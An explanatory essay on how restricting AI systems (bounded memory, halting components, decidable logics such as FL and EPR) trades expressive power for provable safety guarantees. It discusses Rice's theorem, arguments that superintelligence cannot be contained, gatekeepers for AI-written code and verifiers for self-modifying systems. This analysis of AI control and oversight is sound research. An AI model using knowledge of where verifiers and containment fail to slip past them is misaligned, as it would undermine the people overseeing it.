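# Trading expressive power for provable guarantees in AI safety

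## Expressive power, specifications and guarantees

Many proposals in AI safety deliberately limit an AI system so that people can prove something about it. Developers may confine a system to answering questions, cap the memory it computes with, or write its rules in a logic simple enough for a computer to settle every question about them. Such a limit is a *restriction*. It usually causes a *performance loss*, meaning that the system is less useful than it would otherwise be. The loss can be slight, or so large that the system can no longer do the job. This trade is older than AI safety and comes from mathematical logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) recounts how Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that once a language or a machine can express enough, some questions about it have no general method of solution. Researchers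 in program verification have since looked for less expressive languages and machines for which such methods exist.

### Terms

*Expressive power* is the set of functions, behaviours or statements that a class of systems or a language can represent. In logic, one language is strictly more expressive than another if it can express everything the other can and at least one thing the other cannot. *On Angels and Demons* (2026) gives a typical example. Computation Tree Logic, a standard language for describing what a system can do over time, cannot express what a step costs. Two systems that differ only in their costs therefore satisfy the same statements of that logic, while a richer language can distinguish them.

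A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, gives the example "An autonomous car never drives above the speed limit." A *guarantee* is a conclusion about every case the specification covers, under stated assumptions. An example would be a proof that the car keeps to the limit on every road, provided its speedometer is accurate. Ten thousand test drives without speeding would not be a guarantee, because they don't cover every case. A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether a system or an output meets a specification, such as a program that checks the car's control code to determine whether the car can ever speed.

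A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and *complete* if it approves every system that meets it. Neither property is much use alone, since a verifier that rejects every system is sound and one that approves every system is complete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, contrasts exact solvers, which are complete, with abstract interpretation, which computes bounds guaranteed to enclose the network's true values. Abstract interpretation is sound because if every value within the bounds satisfies the specification, the network does too. But if the bounds are loose, it may return "don't know" for a network that meets the specification.

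A question is *decidable* if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input. Whether two whole numbers share a factor is decidable, because Euclid's algorithm always finishes with the right answer. A decidable question is *tractable* if a computer can answer it with realistic time and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the usual formal criterion, which is that the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. Euclid's algorithm meets this criterion, but trying every setting of an input does not, because even a 300-bit input has more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

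### Rice's theorem

The most famous undecidable question, the halting problem, is whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Turing proved by contradiction that no algorithm can answer it for every program and input. If some checker always answered correctly, we could write a program that takes another program's code, uses the checker to determine whether that program halts when given its own code, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When this program is given its own code, the checker's answer about it is wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist.

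Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. In modern terms, a property is *semantic* if it depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that whether an agent ever takes an action outside its allowed set is such a property.

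The proof that safety is undecidable needs only a two-line program. Given any program M and any input, we can build a new program that runs M on that input and then performs a forbidden action. The new program reaches its second line, and is therefore unsafe, exactly when M halts. A verifier that sorted every program correctly into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, prints the two lines as code. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a more careful version, in which the program "solves a puzzle" and then opens a safe. This version runs M as an internal simulation with no outward effects. Otherwise M might open the safe itself without ever halting, and the equivalence would fail.

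The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property. If a program that runs forever and does nothing visible lacks the property, we pick some program Q that has it and build a program that simulates M, then behaves like Q. The new program has the property exactly when M halts. If the silent program has the property, we pick a Q that lacks it, and the new program lacks the property exactly when M halts.

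It is easier to certify that a program violates a prohibition than that it obeys one. If a program opens the safe, anyone who runs it for long enough will see this happen, and the number of steps is a *certificate*, meaning evidence that lets a simple procedure check the answer. A thousand steps without the safe opening don't certify that it will stay closed, since it may open on the next one. Pérez-Acle proves that no system of finite, checkable evidence covers all the programs that never open the safe and only those.

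By itself, Rice's theorem concerns only a verifier for all programs, though *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) and some other works infer from it that nobody can verify the alignment of a general AI. The theorem permits proofs about particular programs. Rice remarked in his paper that special methods will exist for particular functions, and CSER offer the analogy that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure proves or refutes every mathematical statement. Rice's theorem also permits tests of a program's text. In a language where only one instruction can open the safe, a program without that instruction cannot open it, and a verifier can check this by reading the text.

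It also permits general verifiers for restricted classes of programs. Melo and colleagues give the example of a neural network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers. Such a network always finishes, so if its input has L bits, one could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and check every output. If the same network runs inside a loop that ends only when the network emits a stop signal, it is no longer guaranteed to finish. Capping the number of rounds restores decidability.

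Finally, a verifier can be sound for all programs if it may reject some safe ones. The verifier for Linux kernel extensions works this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle shows that every such verifier rejects a safe program about as long as the verifier itself. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes an unsafe action if it finds one. A sound verifier can never issue that certificate, so the program searches forever and does no harm. Pérez-Acle also ran a simulation with 2.2 million random programs. Excluding those whose true status he could not establish, 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and a test of 128 steps caught all of them. Random programs are a poor proxy for real software, and a worse one for code written by a capable AI, but the result is consistent with the proofs, in which the hard cases are programs built to defeat the verifier.

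### A heater, with and without a limit on memory

Suppose a heater controller works from a table. Its sensor gives a whole number of degrees from 10 to 29, the heater is on or off, and a timer counts minutes of continuous heating from 0 to 30, giving 20 × 2 × 31 = 1,240 possible states. Each minute the controller looks up its state and sets the heater for the next minute. If the reading is 24 or more, or the timer is at 30, the heater goes off. Otherwise, a reading of 18 or less turns it on, and any other reading leaves it as it was. The specification is that the heater is never on while the sensor reads 25 or more. Checking the controller against this specification also requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it is enough to assume crudely that the reading changes by at most one degree a minute, whatever the heater does.

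Verifying this controller is mechanical. The verifier starts with a list of every state in which the heater is off, adds every state that can follow one already on the list, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. With only 1,240 states, it must finish soon. If no state on the final list has the heater on at 25 degrees or more, then no run of the controller ever reaches such a state, however long it lasts, because every run passes only through states on the list. The controller passes this check because the heater can be on in the coming minute only if the last reading was 23 or less, and the room can warm by at most one degree in a minute, so the new reading is at most 24. If the room could warm by two degrees in a minute, the verifier would find a violation in the step from 23 to 25 with the heater still on.

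This is a small example of model checking, which Clarke, in *Model Checking*, describes as automatic verification for systems that have finitely many states or a finite-state abstraction. Users write specifications in temporal logic. In the notation of Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), A means "for all futures" and G means "always", so the heater's specification is AG ¬(heater on ∧ reading ≥ 25).

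Suppose the manufacturer replaces the table with a program that has unlimited memory and loops with no fixed end. The new controller can store every reading and search them all for patterns. It can also run one step of an arbitrary program M between readings, and lock the heater on if M ever stops. Such a controller can violate the specification exactly when M halts, so no general method can check all controllers of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the halting problem with a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops when it finds one. If M is that program, nobody could have shown the heater to be safe for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem and thereby that the search never ends. The heater was safe all along, but his proof doesn't help with a controller that runs some other M.

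The controller loses a lot of expressive power in exchange. Among any 1,241 different histories of readings, at least two leave it in the same state, and it must treat those two alike from then on. It cannot distinguish its first winter from its tenth, compare tonight with the same night last year, or follow a schedule of arbitrary length. These limits don't matter for keeping a bedroom below 25 degrees, but they matter a great deal for a controller that is supposed to learn a household's habits over several years.

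More memory makes some of these behaviours possible again, but every extra bit doubles the number of states. Storing a year of hourly readings at five bits each takes 43,800 bits, which multiplies the 1,240 states by 2^43,800. The question is still decidable, but visiting every state is infeasible. Methods that handle many states at once work well on many real systems, but under standard assumptions about the computer they cannot work well on all of them. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them. Limiting a program's running time instead of its memory does not avoid the problem. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so a checker that is never wrong must sometimes run for about as long as the program is allowed to.

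### Where a restriction can go

The table limits the controller's internal computation, which is one of five places to put a restriction. The others are the specification language, the output, the objective and the world model.

Restricting the *specification language* excludes some statements so that an algorithm can decide the rest. For example, *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* (2026) looks for decidable fragments of first-order logic, which is undecidable as a whole.

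Limits on internal computation can be looser than a table. *A Programming Language for Feasible Solutions* (2025) presents PolyC, a language meant to express exactly the functions computable in polynomial time, on the grounds that most components of a software system need no more. *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating Systems* (2025) describes a problem with such restrictions for programs that send each other messages. Many questions become decidable if the channels between the programs satisfy a certain bound on their length, but whether a given system satisfies that bound is undecidable. Engineers therefore need limits that they can build into a system or test for. An algorithm exists for checking a related condition, and researchers have used it to verify programs in Rust and OCaml.

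Restricting a system's *output* places no limits on its internals. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that runs a judging function on each output and substitutes a harmless default for any output the function rejects. This works for any model that always halts, but it takes extra computation, sometimes returns an unhelpful default, and requires someone to write the judging function. For the heater, the filter could be a relay that cuts the power at 25 degrees, which would make even the controller that searches for counterexamples to Fermat safe.

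Changing the *objective* changes what the system has reason to do. Melo and colleagues suggest subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any available reward, so that the system eventually has no reason to keep running. They present this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, but it holds only if the system actually maximises reward minus penalty and is able to stop, and the formula cannot establish either condition.

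Restricting the *world model* means ruling out some possibilities, such as a room warming by two degrees in a minute. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) studies formulas that predict the effects of an intervention from data collected without one. Limiting the class of models makes checking such formulas decidable and tractable. According to the paper, this is not a general solution, and a formula that passes a test against a restricted family of models may fail outside that family.

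### Proof, probability and incentive

One kind of assurance that a restriction can make possible is a *worst-case proof*, like the one for the heater. It covers every case, however rare, as long as its assumptions hold. *Science of Safe AI* notes that such proofs are hard to scale to large systems and require assumptions about the environment.

A *probability bound* limits how likely a violation is. It is weaker, and often easier to get. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* how a proof yields such a bound when its assumptions may be false. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the room warms faster than the model allows in one minute out of ten thousand. Over a week of 10,080 minutes,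 the formula guarantees only about a 36 per cent chance that the heater complies throughout. The true chance may be far higher, since most sudden warmings happen while the heater is off, but the proof no longer establishes that.

Bounds can also come from testing, but these are easy to overstate. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without an intervention, the 95 per cent confidence bound on its failure rate is about three failures per million miles. That bound holds only for driving conditions like those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that such a car probably fails less than once in a million miles, but a car that fails exactly that often, at random, would pass the test 37 per cent of the time.

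The remaining kind of assurance is an *argument that the system has no incentive to do harm*. Dalrymple and colleagues list the requirement that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world among "conservative" specifications, which are meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary. The requirement does not seem sufficient, however. A heater controller whose reward each minute depends only on that minute's temperature gains nothing by overheating the room now for some later advantage, and one can prove this about the objective. But the proof applies to the actual controller only if training produced something that pursues that objective, and Dalrymple and colleagues count the failure of AI systems to adopt their designers' goals among the central problems of the field. A controller can also do harm without any incentive, for example by overheating the room because its sensor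 is faulty.

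## Do impossibility theorems rule out AI that is both general and provably safe?

Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs, so by itself it doesn't rule out proving that some AI system is safe. An argument that generality conflicts with provable safety needs a further premise about what a general AI would be like. Different arguments assume that it could run any program, that it would match people on every problem, or that it would keep rewriting its own code. The core theorems are sound, but these added premises need more support than the arguments give them.

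### An AI that can run any program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, model a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. They grant that a perfectly reliable set of control strategies already exists, so the only remaining question is whether a given R, run on a given D, will harm humans. If an algorithm could answer this for every R and D, a controller could block the harmful runs and allow the rest. They prove that no algorithm can, using the same two-line program, which runs an arbitrary machine and then does harm.

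To extend this argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R, being arbitrarily complex, must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They conclude that nobody can compute whether a superintelligence will do harm, and that containing one is therefore impossible in principle.

Under the theorem's definition, a machine is containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". This requires a verifier that is complete as well as sound. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude a controller that blocks every harmful run and a few harmless ones. Such a controller wouldn't meet the definition, but it would satisfy most people who want to keep a dangerous AI in a box.

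CSER reply that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then halts is easy to predict, even if it is written in a language that can express any computation. Alfonseca and colleagues' own discussion of busy beavers, the n-state Turing machines that write the most symbols before halting, illustrates this. No algorithm identifies them for every n, and the paper mentions about 40 five-state machines that nobody had yet proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, determined whether each five-state machine halts and verified the proof by computer.

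However, undecidable questions can also arise about a single program. An interpreter that runs whatever program it receives is one fixed program, and no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will halt. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) goes further, using the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But the undecidable problem for the interpreter is determining which inputs make it halt. Whether any input can make it open a safe is a single yes-or-no question, and the answer may be obvious. Some input will open the safe if the interpreter's language has an instruction that does so. If neither the language nor anything else connects the interpreter to the safe, no input will open it, and the interpreter can still run every program.

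The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on treating the arbitrary machine as isolated from the external world. So a system that can run any program can still be proved safe. The problem arises when a designer lets the result of an arbitrary computation determine whether a harmful action takes place.

CSER also replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary, and a capable system would presumably pick routines that are likely to finish and to help. As Turing observed, a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but we don't call people unpredictable in principle because of that. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated a reply like this. They claim that restricted classes of programs are useless for containing superintelligence, because problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate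 change rule out the restrictions. But they don't say why these problems need unbounded computation, and a simulation of an epidemic over a thousand days, for example, has a fixed end.

A ban on unfamiliar subroutines could still make AI agents much less useful, because they now write and run their own code and much of their usefulness depends on it. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant, and finds a milder restriction. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program. A list on which the gatekeeper can always reach a verdict exists exactly when some decidable set contains all the obligatory programs and no forbidden ones. The assistant could then write any program, but only those on the list would run. Whether such a list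 can hold enough useful programs depends on the job, and can't be determined by a theorem about all programs.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. CSER accept that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, and they call this a great potential source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might bring the error rate in judging harmfulness arbitrarily close to zero, though not to zero. They also say that we cannot use computability theory to determine whether the practical confidence we have in phone apps would be justified for a superintelligence.

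### Building from parts that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result and therefore propose that developers build AI only from a finite set of models and operations already proved aligned, rather than try to prove an arbitrary AI aligned afterwards. These parts can still be combined into infinitely many systems. Melo and colleagues call a system "aligned" if their judging function, or *judge*, accepts its output for every input.

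The parts have to halt because otherwise the judge would have no output to assess. Ordinary neural network layers do halt, since they consist of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions, each of which takes finite time.

Agents can lose this guarantee even when developers cap the length of each reply, because an agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may itself have no cap. A judge written for single replies also does not assess the combined effect of a series of replies. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter, or an internal parameter that eventually forces the system into a final state it cannot leave. They would limit the final states to about 32 so that human specialists could examine each one.

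With such a cap, checking an agent is a finite task, but it may still be intractable. If the agent reads L bits in each of N rounds, a judge of whole sequences must check 2^(NL) possible input sequences. Ten rounds of 30 bits already give 2^300 sequences, which is too many to check. Melo and colleagues say that a useful limit should be about 2^80 steps.

The proposal also depends on whether the guarantees for individual operations still hold when developers combine them. A chain of operations that each halt will also halt, but a chain of aligned operations may not be aligned. Suppose the judge accepts any output that raises a patient's dose by at most 10 milligrams. An operation that adds 10 milligrams always passes, but two in a row add 20, and the judge rejects the result. Other properties do survive composition. In one of the examples Melo and colleagues give, each operation clips its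 result to lie between 0 and 1, so the result of any chain of them also lies in that range.

Melo and colleagues require operations that both have the property and preserve it, which is the right condition. Meeting that condition is most of the work, though, and they offer no operations that preserve anything like "gives harmless advice". They plan to apply the idea to language models later. They also point out that guaranteed halting makes alignment checkable but doesn't make a system aligned, and that the same methods could produce a provably misaligned system.

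Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. So even if every AI and every environment is finite, there is no general method for certifying safety across all finite environments. This is an obstacle for specifications about the environment, such as "nobody comes to harm", but not for specifications about which outputs may follow which inputs. A capped agent can distinguish at most 2^(NL) histories, however many worlds could have produced them, so checking all those histories covers every world. To get this guarantee, developers have to settle for a specification about the system's outputs.

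### A program that asks the AI about itself

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, under the following definitions. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume it is safe. It is *generally intelligent* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to some instance of a task, the system has some chance of solving that instance too.

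One of their tasks is to say whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. Take an AI called A that always replies in finite time with "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, which they name after Gödel, that has access to A and to its own source code. It works like this:

1. Ask A whether this very program is well-behaved.
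2. If A replies "well-behaved", loop forever.
3. If A gives any other reply, stop.

If A replies "well-behaved", the program loops forever, so A has made a false claim and is not safe. If A replies "not well-behaved", the program stops, so A's claim is again false. A safe A can therefore only reply "don't know", but then the program stops, so it is well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning to prove that the program halts. That person has solved an instance that A cannot solve, so A is not an AGI.

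A longer version of the argument covers an A that acts randomly or sometimes never replies. Here the Gödel program takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A's working on P. It checks that the record is a possible run of A. If it is, and it ends in "well-behaved", the Gödel program runs P on the same two inputs and puts the word "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it stops. When A is safe, the Gödel program always finishes, because it runs P only if A has correctly called P well-behaved. Now suppose that some possible run of A called the Gödel program itself well-behaved. Given its own code and the record of that run, the Gödel program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible for a finite output. So a safe A never calls the Gödel program well-behaved, whatever random choices A makes.

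Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning by treating each stage of a program's execution as a state and halting as the goal. They also prove that for any size T there is a finite graph in which a person can show in a few lines that one point is unreachable from another, but A must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps. If A always halts, then even when the probabilities it states need only be within 0.25 of the truth, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which A abstains.

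It is less clear that A lacks any ability that the person has. A could store the whole proof that the program halts if A is safe, but it cannot announce the conclusion, because announcing it would make it false. People are in the same position. Suppose a program asks Alice, a mathematician who never says anything false, whether it will stop. It gives her an hour to reply, then stops unless she has said that it will. Bob, who trusts Alice, can prove that the program stops, but Alice can't say so without being wrong. By the definition above, Alice falls short of general human intelligence, which suggests that the definition is too strict.

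Panigrahy and Sharan consider whether developers could avoid the problem by training a new version of A that handles the troublesome program. They correctly answer that the new version will have a troublesome program of its own. But developers could also ask a different AI. Just as Bob can answer the question about Alice, a second trusted system can answer the question about A, because only A itself is unable to answer it.

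Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is a worst case and that the AI might still solve a vast number of interesting instances. They also speculate that questions which refer back to the AI may not be far-fetched once systems are general enough. For instance, an AI might review the code of an agent that consults the same AI. If the agent does the opposite of whatever the review predicts, the AI must abstain, but the loss is small because someone only has to pass the code to another reviewer.

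The result depends even more on its definition of safety, under which a system that truthfully explained how to make a nerve agent would be safe and one that got a crossword clue wrong would not. In the published version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan replace "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning" but keep the same central proof. The new title describes the result better. This version also has a theorem about recognising programs that enter "harmful" states, which sounds closer to what most people mean by safety. The theorem assumes that A itself never enters such states and shows that A cannot recognise every harmless program, so it is compatible with a proof that A is harmless.

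### Systems that rewrite themselves

The remaining argument concerns an AI that changes its own code. It assumes that a fixed rule writes each new program from the current one, and that this rule turns at least some safe programs into unsafe ones. Under some further technical conditions, Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide, for every starting program, whether the next change will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. Some conclude from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe, and that any such system is narrow.

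The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input, and each new version begins by running the previous version on 0 and on 1. If the two answers agree, the new version ignores its own input and returns that answer plus one. If they differ, it loops forever. A program that returns its input unchanged is safe, but it gives different answers to 0 and 1, so its successor never answers anything. This example meets all the conditions of the theorem, and no algorithm can classify every starting program correctly.

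But suppose we start from a program that always returns 0, and each new version always returns a number one higher than the last. A short induction proves that every later version will answer every input, even though the behaviour changes at every step. A more useful system of the same form is a heater controller that rewrites its timetable every night to suit the household but cannot rewrite the part of its program that always switches the heater off at 24 degrees.

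Defenders of the argument concede that a fixed system on a fixed finite machine can be verified at a given moment, and that the theorem may no longer apply if the system can make only a limited set of permitted changes. These concessions matter because developers don't need to know in advance that the next version will be safe. They can verify each version before it runs and keep the old one if the proof fails. This takes time, and developers lose any good changes that they cannot prove safe.

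Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, measured the second of these losses. The verifier needs a starting version that is safe with some margin m, and a bound L on how much the relevant behaviour can shift when the system's parameters move by one unit. Any change smaller than m/L is then certain to be safe, and the verifier approves only such changes. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with an add-on of 147,456 adjustable numbers, the verifier approved no unsafe changes and about 35 per cent of the safe ones. At that size the guarantee depends on an estimate of L, and Scrivens has a proven bound only for add-ons of up to 17,408 numbers. Someone also has to establish a new margin for any change outside the approved region.

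A gate that relies on a statistical classifier does much worse. When safe and unsafe changes look partly alike, a classifier can't approve fewer unsafe changes without also approving fewer safe ones. Scrivens considers a million proposed changes and caps the sum of their false-approval rates at one. The classifier's correct-approval rates then add up to at most about 87, compared with about 500,000 for a verifier that can prove half of all safe changes safe. The verifier on GPT-2 proved a smaller share than that, but even a tenth of that rate would give a total of about 50,000.

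A verifier can read the code as well as test behaviour, which is how the check of the heater covers runs of any length. Defenders of the argument also hold that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a finite amount of behaviour, so some version will pass its checks and misbehave elsewhere. This is true of verifiers that only run tests.

The label "narrow" also depends on a definition. In the argument, a system is general only if it can modify itself without restriction, so a language model with fixed weights would be narrow even if it proved theorems, wrote software and diagnosed illnesses.

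Finally, a supervisor can check a general AI's changes without being as expressive as the AI. If the AI has to supply a proof with each change, a short program can confirm that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones. People can verify that program once, and it doesn't have to change when the AI does. This answers the objection that a supervisor must be as expressive as the AI it checks, and so needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. Pérez-Acle's proof that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits or more itself appears to support the objection, but that bound applies to checkers that are never wrong and never abstain.

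## Logics and policy languages restricted so that questions can be decided

A short program can check a proof, but someone has to find it first, and no algorithm can always tell whether a proof exists when the rules are written in full first-order logic. In the 1980s, researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that stores facts so programs can reason from them, began to argue openly about how much expressive power to give up to avoid this problem.

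### One operator

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, consider a program that stores facts and answers questions about what follows from them. In their example, a robot asks the program whether it is raining or where its umbrella is. If the facts are written in full first-order logic, the robot may wait forever for an answer. A time limit would guarantee some answer, but then nobody could say in general which conclusions the program would miss. Levesque and Brachman therefore prefer to restrict the language until the program can quickly draw every conclusion that follows.

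Their test case is FL, a small language for describing kinds of things. It has four operators:

- AND combines descriptions, so (AND person male) describes a man or boy.
- ALL constrains everything that stands in some relation, so (ALL child doctor) describes anyone whose children are all doctors.
- SOME requires at least one such thing, so (SOME child) describes a parent.
- RESTR narrows a relation, so (RESTR child male) is the relation "son".

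One description *subsumes* a second if everything that fits the second must also fit the first, whatever the facts are. For example, "person" subsumes "person with a child". A program that can decide subsumption can sort new concepts into a hierarchy automatically.

Without RESTR, deciding subsumption is easy. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (1984), Brachman and Levesque give an algorithm that removes nested ANDs, merges all the ALL conditions on the same relation, and then looks for a match in the narrower description for each part of the broader one. This takes on the order of n² steps for descriptions of length n. With RESTR, the problem is co-NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is true under every setting of its variables, which almost all complexity theorists believe no polynomial-time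 algorithm can do. The 1984 paper calls the problem co-NP-complete, which would also put an upper bound on its difficulty, but the proof establishes only hardness, which is all the 1985 paper claims.

RESTR forces the program to reason by cases. Suppose that all of Ann's friends who have children are doctors, and that all of her friends whose children are all lawyers are doctors too. Then all of Ann's friends are doctors. Those with children are doctors by the first condition. Those without children meet the second condition because they have no child who isn't a lawyer, so they are doctors too. Neither condition implies the conclusion alone, so an algorithm that matches one part at a time misses it. Each additional split of this kind can double the number of combinations the program must consider.

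However, dropping RESTR prevents some inferences. Brachman and Levesque use RESTR to describe a person who has at least one child, and whose sons are all lawyers and daughters are all doctors. Without it, a user could add "son" as a basic relation, but the program would have no way to represent that sons are children. It therefore could not infer that if someone's children are all lawyers, their sons are too.

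The expressive power an operator adds to a language is a poor predictor of how much computation it requires. Brachman and Levesque report that subsumption stays tractable when one adds "at least n" and chains of relations to the language without RESTR, which is enough to describe a person with at least two grandchildren.

### Doyle and Patil's reply

Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, reply that such restrictions make a general-purpose system useless for the work it was meant to do. Much of their evidence comes from NIKL, a system whose language for defining concepts has neither "or" nor "not". NIKL cannot define a legally employable person in the United States as someone of employable age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant, because that definition needs "or". It cannot define "unemployed person" either, because that needs "not". It also cannot express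 recursive definitions, such as defining a person at risk of infection as someone in contact with a person who is infected or at risk.

Users can still enter such a concept as a bare name, but then the program cannot work out where it belongs in the hierarchy. Researchers who rewrote ABEL, a program that diagnosed acid-base and electrolyte disorders, found that NIKL could classify fewer than a third of its concepts. The restrictions are not to blame for all of the rest, since some were natural kinds, like "cat", which have no exact definition in any language. Doyle and Patil don't say how many. A clearer drawback of the restrictions is that they left ABEL incompatible with another medical program. The two had shared a representation of causes and some software, but after both were rewritten, each had its own workaround for what NIKL couldn't express.

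NIKL included an equivalent of RESTR, which made it more expressive than the language Brachman and Levesque had shown to be tractable, so the definitions that NIKL could not express could not be expressed in that smaller language either. NIKL's classifier could take exponential time in the worst case, but in practice it answered quickly. Doyle and Patil conclude that worst-case time is the wrong standard. They would rather have a fully expressive language with a classifier that sometimes misses a conclusion, and let the calling program interrupt any query that takes too long. Where speed matters, they suggest limiting a troublesome construct instead of banning it, for example by allowing only a few short uses of "or".

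Whether an interrupted query is acceptable depends on whether the system has a safe default. A gatekeeper can refuse any request it has not cleared within a second, which makes it sound but incomplete. Levesque and Brachman's robot has no such default, since doing nothing may be as bad as doing the wrong thing.

The two sides disagree less about languages designed for a single task. Levesque and Brachman say that no language is best overall, and Doyle and Patil say that no language can be both expressive enough and fast enough for every application. Neither claim rules out a restricted language that suits a particular task.

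### Effectively propositional logic

Some fragments of first-order logic are decidable and still quite expressive. One of the most useful is *effectively propositional logic*, or EPR. In its basic form, a sentence may contain names and relations but not functions such as "the mother of x", and all its "there is" quantifiers (∃) must come before its "for every" quantifiers (∀).

If such a sentence is true in any situation, it is true in a small one. Suppose that ∃a ∃b ∀x φ, where φ has no quantifiers, is true in some situation, possibly an infinite one. We keep two things that can serve as a and b, along with anything the sentence names, and discard everything else. The ∀ part was true of everything before, so it is still true of the things that remain. The sentence has no functions, so nothing in it can refer to a discarded thing. The small situation has at most as many members as the sentence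 has names and ∃ quantifiers, so a computer can try every possibility.

For example, suppose that some programs can shut down others. No program can shut itself down, and if x can shut down y and y can shut down z, then x can shut down z. Does it follow that no two programs can shut each other down? To find out, we add the opposite of the claim to the rules and check whether they can all be true together. Writing S(x, y) for "x can shut down y", the sentence to test is:

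∃a ∃b ∀x ∀y ∀z [S(a, b) ∧ S(b, a) ∧ ¬S(x, x) ∧ (S(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) → S(x, z))]

The sentence has two ∃ quantifiers and no names, so we need to consider at most two programs. Two programs form four ordered pairs, and S either holds or fails for each, which gives 16 situations. A single program adds two more. The sentence is false in all 18, because S(a, b) and S(b, a) together imply S(a, a), which the rules forbid. The claim therefore holds for any number of programs. If we drop the rule about x, y and z, the same search finds a counterexample in which two programs can each shut down the other.

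The order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose we add to the original rules that for every program there is one that can shut it down, written ∀x ∃y S(y, x). Each program then requires another, and the rules prevent this chain from returning to an earlier program. Only an infinite collection of programs can satisfy all the rules, so searching through small situations will not find a solution.

EPR is not always tractable, though. A relation among three things, in a situation with only ten members, already has 2^1,000 possible settings.

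An extended form of EPR also allows "for every ... there is ..." between different types of thing, as long as the types never form a loop. For example, it allows "every two committees have a member in common". If we start with two committees and add the members this statement requires, we add a few people and then stop. If we also say that every person chairs a committee, each new person may require a new committee, which may require new people, and the process may never end.

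### Rewriting Paxos

In *Paxos Made EPR*, Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017) note that some researchers had suspected decidable logics were too restrictive to be useful. Padon's team tested this on Paxos, a family of protocols that let a group of computers agree on one value even when messages get lost and machines stop. Google uses Paxos in its Chubby lock service, and Amazon relies heavily on similar algorithms.

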